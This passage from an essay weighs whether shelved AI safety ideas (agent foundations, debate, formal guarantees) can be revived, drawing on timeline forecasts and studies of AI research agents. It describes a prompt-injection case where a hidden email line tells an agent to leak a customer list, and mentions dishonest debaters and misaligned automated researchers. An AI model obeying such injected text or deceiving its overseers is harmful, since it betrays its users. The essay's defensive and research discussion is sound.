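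The decision scattered people who understood the work. One of them, Abram Demski, reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for just over a month and had not yet secured funding. A commenter on the newsletter had drafted an open letter urging MIRI to keep the team, so that the research would be ready if AI could one day help with it, but then decided that an independent organization would suit the work better. According to a later comment, one attempt to start one had raised little money. Agent foundations still seems to depend on individuals and small groups in 2026.

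AI safety via debate has done better. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie. Language models could not yet argue well enough to test this, so the paper used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple program that saw only six pixels of each picture, identified 59.4 percent of the digits when the pixels were random and 88.9 percent when two debaters chose them.

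Language models later became good enough to debate, but the method also had a flaw. A dishonest debater can make a long argument containing a mistake that the honest debater may be unable to find, even while knowing that the conclusion is false. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed new rules called prover-estimator debate. One side splits its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, if small errors in the estimates don't change the answer too much. The same year the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving works, outlined how debate could support the case that an AI system is safe.

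Debate therefore needed an invention as well as better conditions, much as CHERI needed a pointer format that suited C. It is also an imperfect example of a shelved idea, because some researchers worked on it throughout. The problem it addresses remains open, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) still gives supervising such systems as an example of alignment work that is hard to check.

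Formal safety guarantees have the longest history of the three. Neumann's group was aiming for provable security in the 1970s with PSOS. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) applied that aim to AI. The approach needs a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI will meet that standard or puts an upper bound on the probability that it won't. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a related programme.

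Writing proofs used to take so much labour that few projects could do it, and AI systems have become much better at it. But a proof is only as good as the description it starts from. The Morello proof started from a detailed description of the instruction set, and even that left out the circuits. Nobody has a comparable description of what happens when an AI system gives medical advice to millions of people. In 2026 formal proofs cover some chips, operating system kernels and other programs, but not the behaviour of a general AI system in the world.

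### One revival is weak evidence

None of these ideas is as clear an example as capability hardware, which people remember partly because it came back. CHERI shows that shelved ideas can return, but to estimate how often they do, one would need a list that also includes ideas nobody has resumed so far, such as Linn's Rekursiv.

This matters less if preserving an idea takes little work. Preserving an idea is worthwhile if pV > c, where p is the chance that the idea returns, V is the value of having it ready, and c is the cost of preserving it. Even a small p could justify the few months one researcher might need to write up an agenda so that a stranger could follow it. Employing a team for decades would require a much larger p. The analogy is therefore a stronger argument for good archives than for permanent institutes, although people cannot put questions to an archive as they could to David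 Wheeler and Paul Karger.

A more serious difference is that capability machines already worked when their builders stopped developing them, and both CAP and System/38 had regular users. Agent foundations has produced theorems but has not yet led to a safer AI system that people use. If its missing conditions arrive, researchers may discover that the theory doesn't apply to real AI. In 2010, CHERI's founders didn't yet have a capability design that suited C, but they knew that hardware could enforce capabilities.

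### How many years remain

Alignment research may have much less time than the decades capability hardware had. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their group, the AI Futures Project, also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI accounted for some 80 percent of the acceleration.

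The group's forecasts have changed quickly. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so much acceleration by November was less than 4 percent even in its most aggressive model. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the group's AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 percent.

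Others have expected a longer wait. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for human-level AI was nine years, and one person said 52. Some forecasters argue for several decades because they doubt that AI can dramatically speed up its own development through better software alone, and they expect AI agents to struggle with practical tasks that people find easy. The MIRI poll long predates METR's estimate, but the wide disagreement is a reason not to plan for a single date.

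A simple model shows how much the date matters. Suppose a shelved idea has a constant yearly chance of revival and an average wait of 40 years, the gap between the start of CAP and the start of CHERI. The chance that it returns within t years is:

1 − e<sup>−t/40</sup>

This gives a shelved idea a 7 percent chance of returning within three years and a 39 percent chance within 20 years. Counting from guarded pointers to CHERI would reduce the average wait to 16 years and raise the three-year chance to 17 percent. Both estimates are based on an idea that did return, so the true chance for a typical shelved idea is probably lower.

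Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that planners should consider both how likely each scenario is and how much their work would achieve in it. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance of having three years and a 30 percent chance of having 20. If a shelved idea waits 40 years on average to be revived, the overall chance of revival is about 17 percent, and 70 percent of that comes from the 20-year scenario. Someone who expects fast progress might therefore still preserve an idea mainly in case progress is slow.

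### AI that could finish the work

Vladimir Nesov argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that even if people would need decades to complete a theory, AIs might do it much faster. People will have to tell the AIs what to work on, and can do so better if they already understand the subject. Without partly developed agendas, they would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement. Nesov thought this applied especially to agent foundations and decision theory, which have few immediate uses.

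In the model, if everything about a revival happened ten times as fast, the average wait would fall from 40 years to four, and the chance of revival within three years would rise from 7 to 53 percent.

Several people who replied to Nesov were unconvinced. Charbel-Raphaël guessed that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful, because it takes time away from policy and from monitoring today's systems. A mistaken agenda could also lead future AI researchers in the wrong direction. Another objection was that the AI that is supposed to finish the work may itself be misaligned.

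Experiments in 2026 give some idea of what AI agents can do as researchers. Chen and colleagues used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and continued for up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents had an advantage, though, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the winning method was the best of roughly 150.

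Chen and colleagues also tested whether human direction helps. In 30 runs the agents started from a human idea, and in 30 others they chose their own. The human ideas did not improve the results. This seems to count against Nesov, though all the agents had access to a survey of the existing literature, so they were still building on human work. The result suggests that access to a well-documented field may be enough, and that a human-chosen starting idea adds little when benchmarks show which methods work.

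Agent foundations has no such benchmarks, so an AI working on it would need good judgement about which directions are promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. Guessing would give 50 percent, and another human researcher would agree an estimated 77 percent of the time.

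AI does much better when a score shows whether an experiment worked. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts on eight AI research tasks, using the same coding agent to run every model's experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert on each task.

These results support Nesov's claim that human guidance will be valuable, since AI is still poor at judging research proposals. But they make it harder to trust an AI that says it has finished a theory. Chen and colleagues cite a similar warning that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where people fail to notice their mistakes. Formal guarantees might benefit most from automated research, because a computer can check a proof regardless of who wrote it, although it cannot check whether the proof describes the world accurately.

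### Research is only part of the wait

The 53 percent figure assumes that AI also speeds up adoption. Suppose instead that the 40-year wait consists of two stages, research and then adoption, each lasting 20 years on average with a constant yearly chance of ending. The chance of completing both within three years is then:

| What becomes ten times faster | Average total wait | Chance within three years |
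|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 40 years | 1% |
| **Research only** | 22 years | 7% |
| **Research and adoption** | 4 years | 44% |

The equal division is invented, but the table shows why faster research may achieve little by itself. CHERI's designers had found most of what they needed by 2020, but six years later few people outside research had a CHERI processor. Better research tools can help engineers design a chip, but they don't build a factory, make an electricity company replace working equipment, or get competing companies to agree on a standard.

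An alignment method might spread faster than a chip, since a company can change how it trains its next model without replacing its customers' hardware, but someone still has to choose it. Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that AI companies' research agents will probably ignore an agenda that the companies' leaders don't respect. Researchers who want their ideas to survive should therefore make them credible to those leaders now.

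John Wentworth (johnswentworth) disagreed, arguing that as long as one leading company sells access to its models, outside researchers can use them to pursue their own agendas. Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies also control most of the computing power and may reserve it for their own research. Thane Ruthenis added that the companies might stop selling access to their best models once those models became dangerous or too valuable to share.

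Wentworth's point applies mainly to research. Outsiders could finish a theory with a rented model, but they could not make an AI company use it. CHERI's designers were in a similar position when they had built a working processor and then had to persuade chip makers to adopt it.

### Capabilities for AI agents

Capabilities have also entered AI safety directly, as a defence for AI agents that read email or web pages on a user's behalf. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or page in the hope that the agent will follow them. An agent that follows them is much like Hardy's compiler, because it uses one party's authority to carry out another's request.

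Debenedetti and colleagues introduced a defence called CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks an agent to send an invoice to the address in Dana's latest email. An attacker has slipped a line into that email telling the agent to send out the customer list instead. With CaMeL, the following happens:

1. A "privileged" language model, which sees the user's request but not the email, writes a short program to fetch the email, find the address and send the invoice there.
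2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A separate "quarantined" model reads the email and extracts the address. It has no tools, so it cannot send anything even if the hidden line deceives it.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. The invoice has a label too.
5. Before sending the invoice, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the attacker has also replaced Dana's address, a policy that limits who may read the invoice can stop the message.

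CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they differ from the capabilities that Dennis and Van Horn defined. A label records where a piece of data came from and who may read it, rather than giving its holder access to an object. The interpreter uses this record to decide whether to allow an action. *CaMeLoT* (2026) traces the approach to security research on information flow, including work from 1977 and 1982. CaMeL therefore reuses the principle of checking authority for each action more than the design of any capability machine. But as on those machines, the program that handles untrusted data cannot change the records that limit it.

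*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for AI agents. Debenedetti and colleagues found that an agent with CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an agent without it.

CaMeL could spread faster than CHERI because it needs no new hardware and does not change the language model. But it wasn't workable until models could turn a request into a working program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which studies CaMeL in groups of cooperating agents, predicts that the loss of usefulness CaMeL causes will shrink as models improve at planning and writing code.

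CaMeL's plans also limit what anyone can prove about an agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that they are written in a restricted form of Python, whose flexible types and error handling make a program difficult to analyse before it runs. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan in advance. This is a small-scale version of the guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues want. The verification can establish which actions a plan permits, but not whether the email the plan relies on is true.
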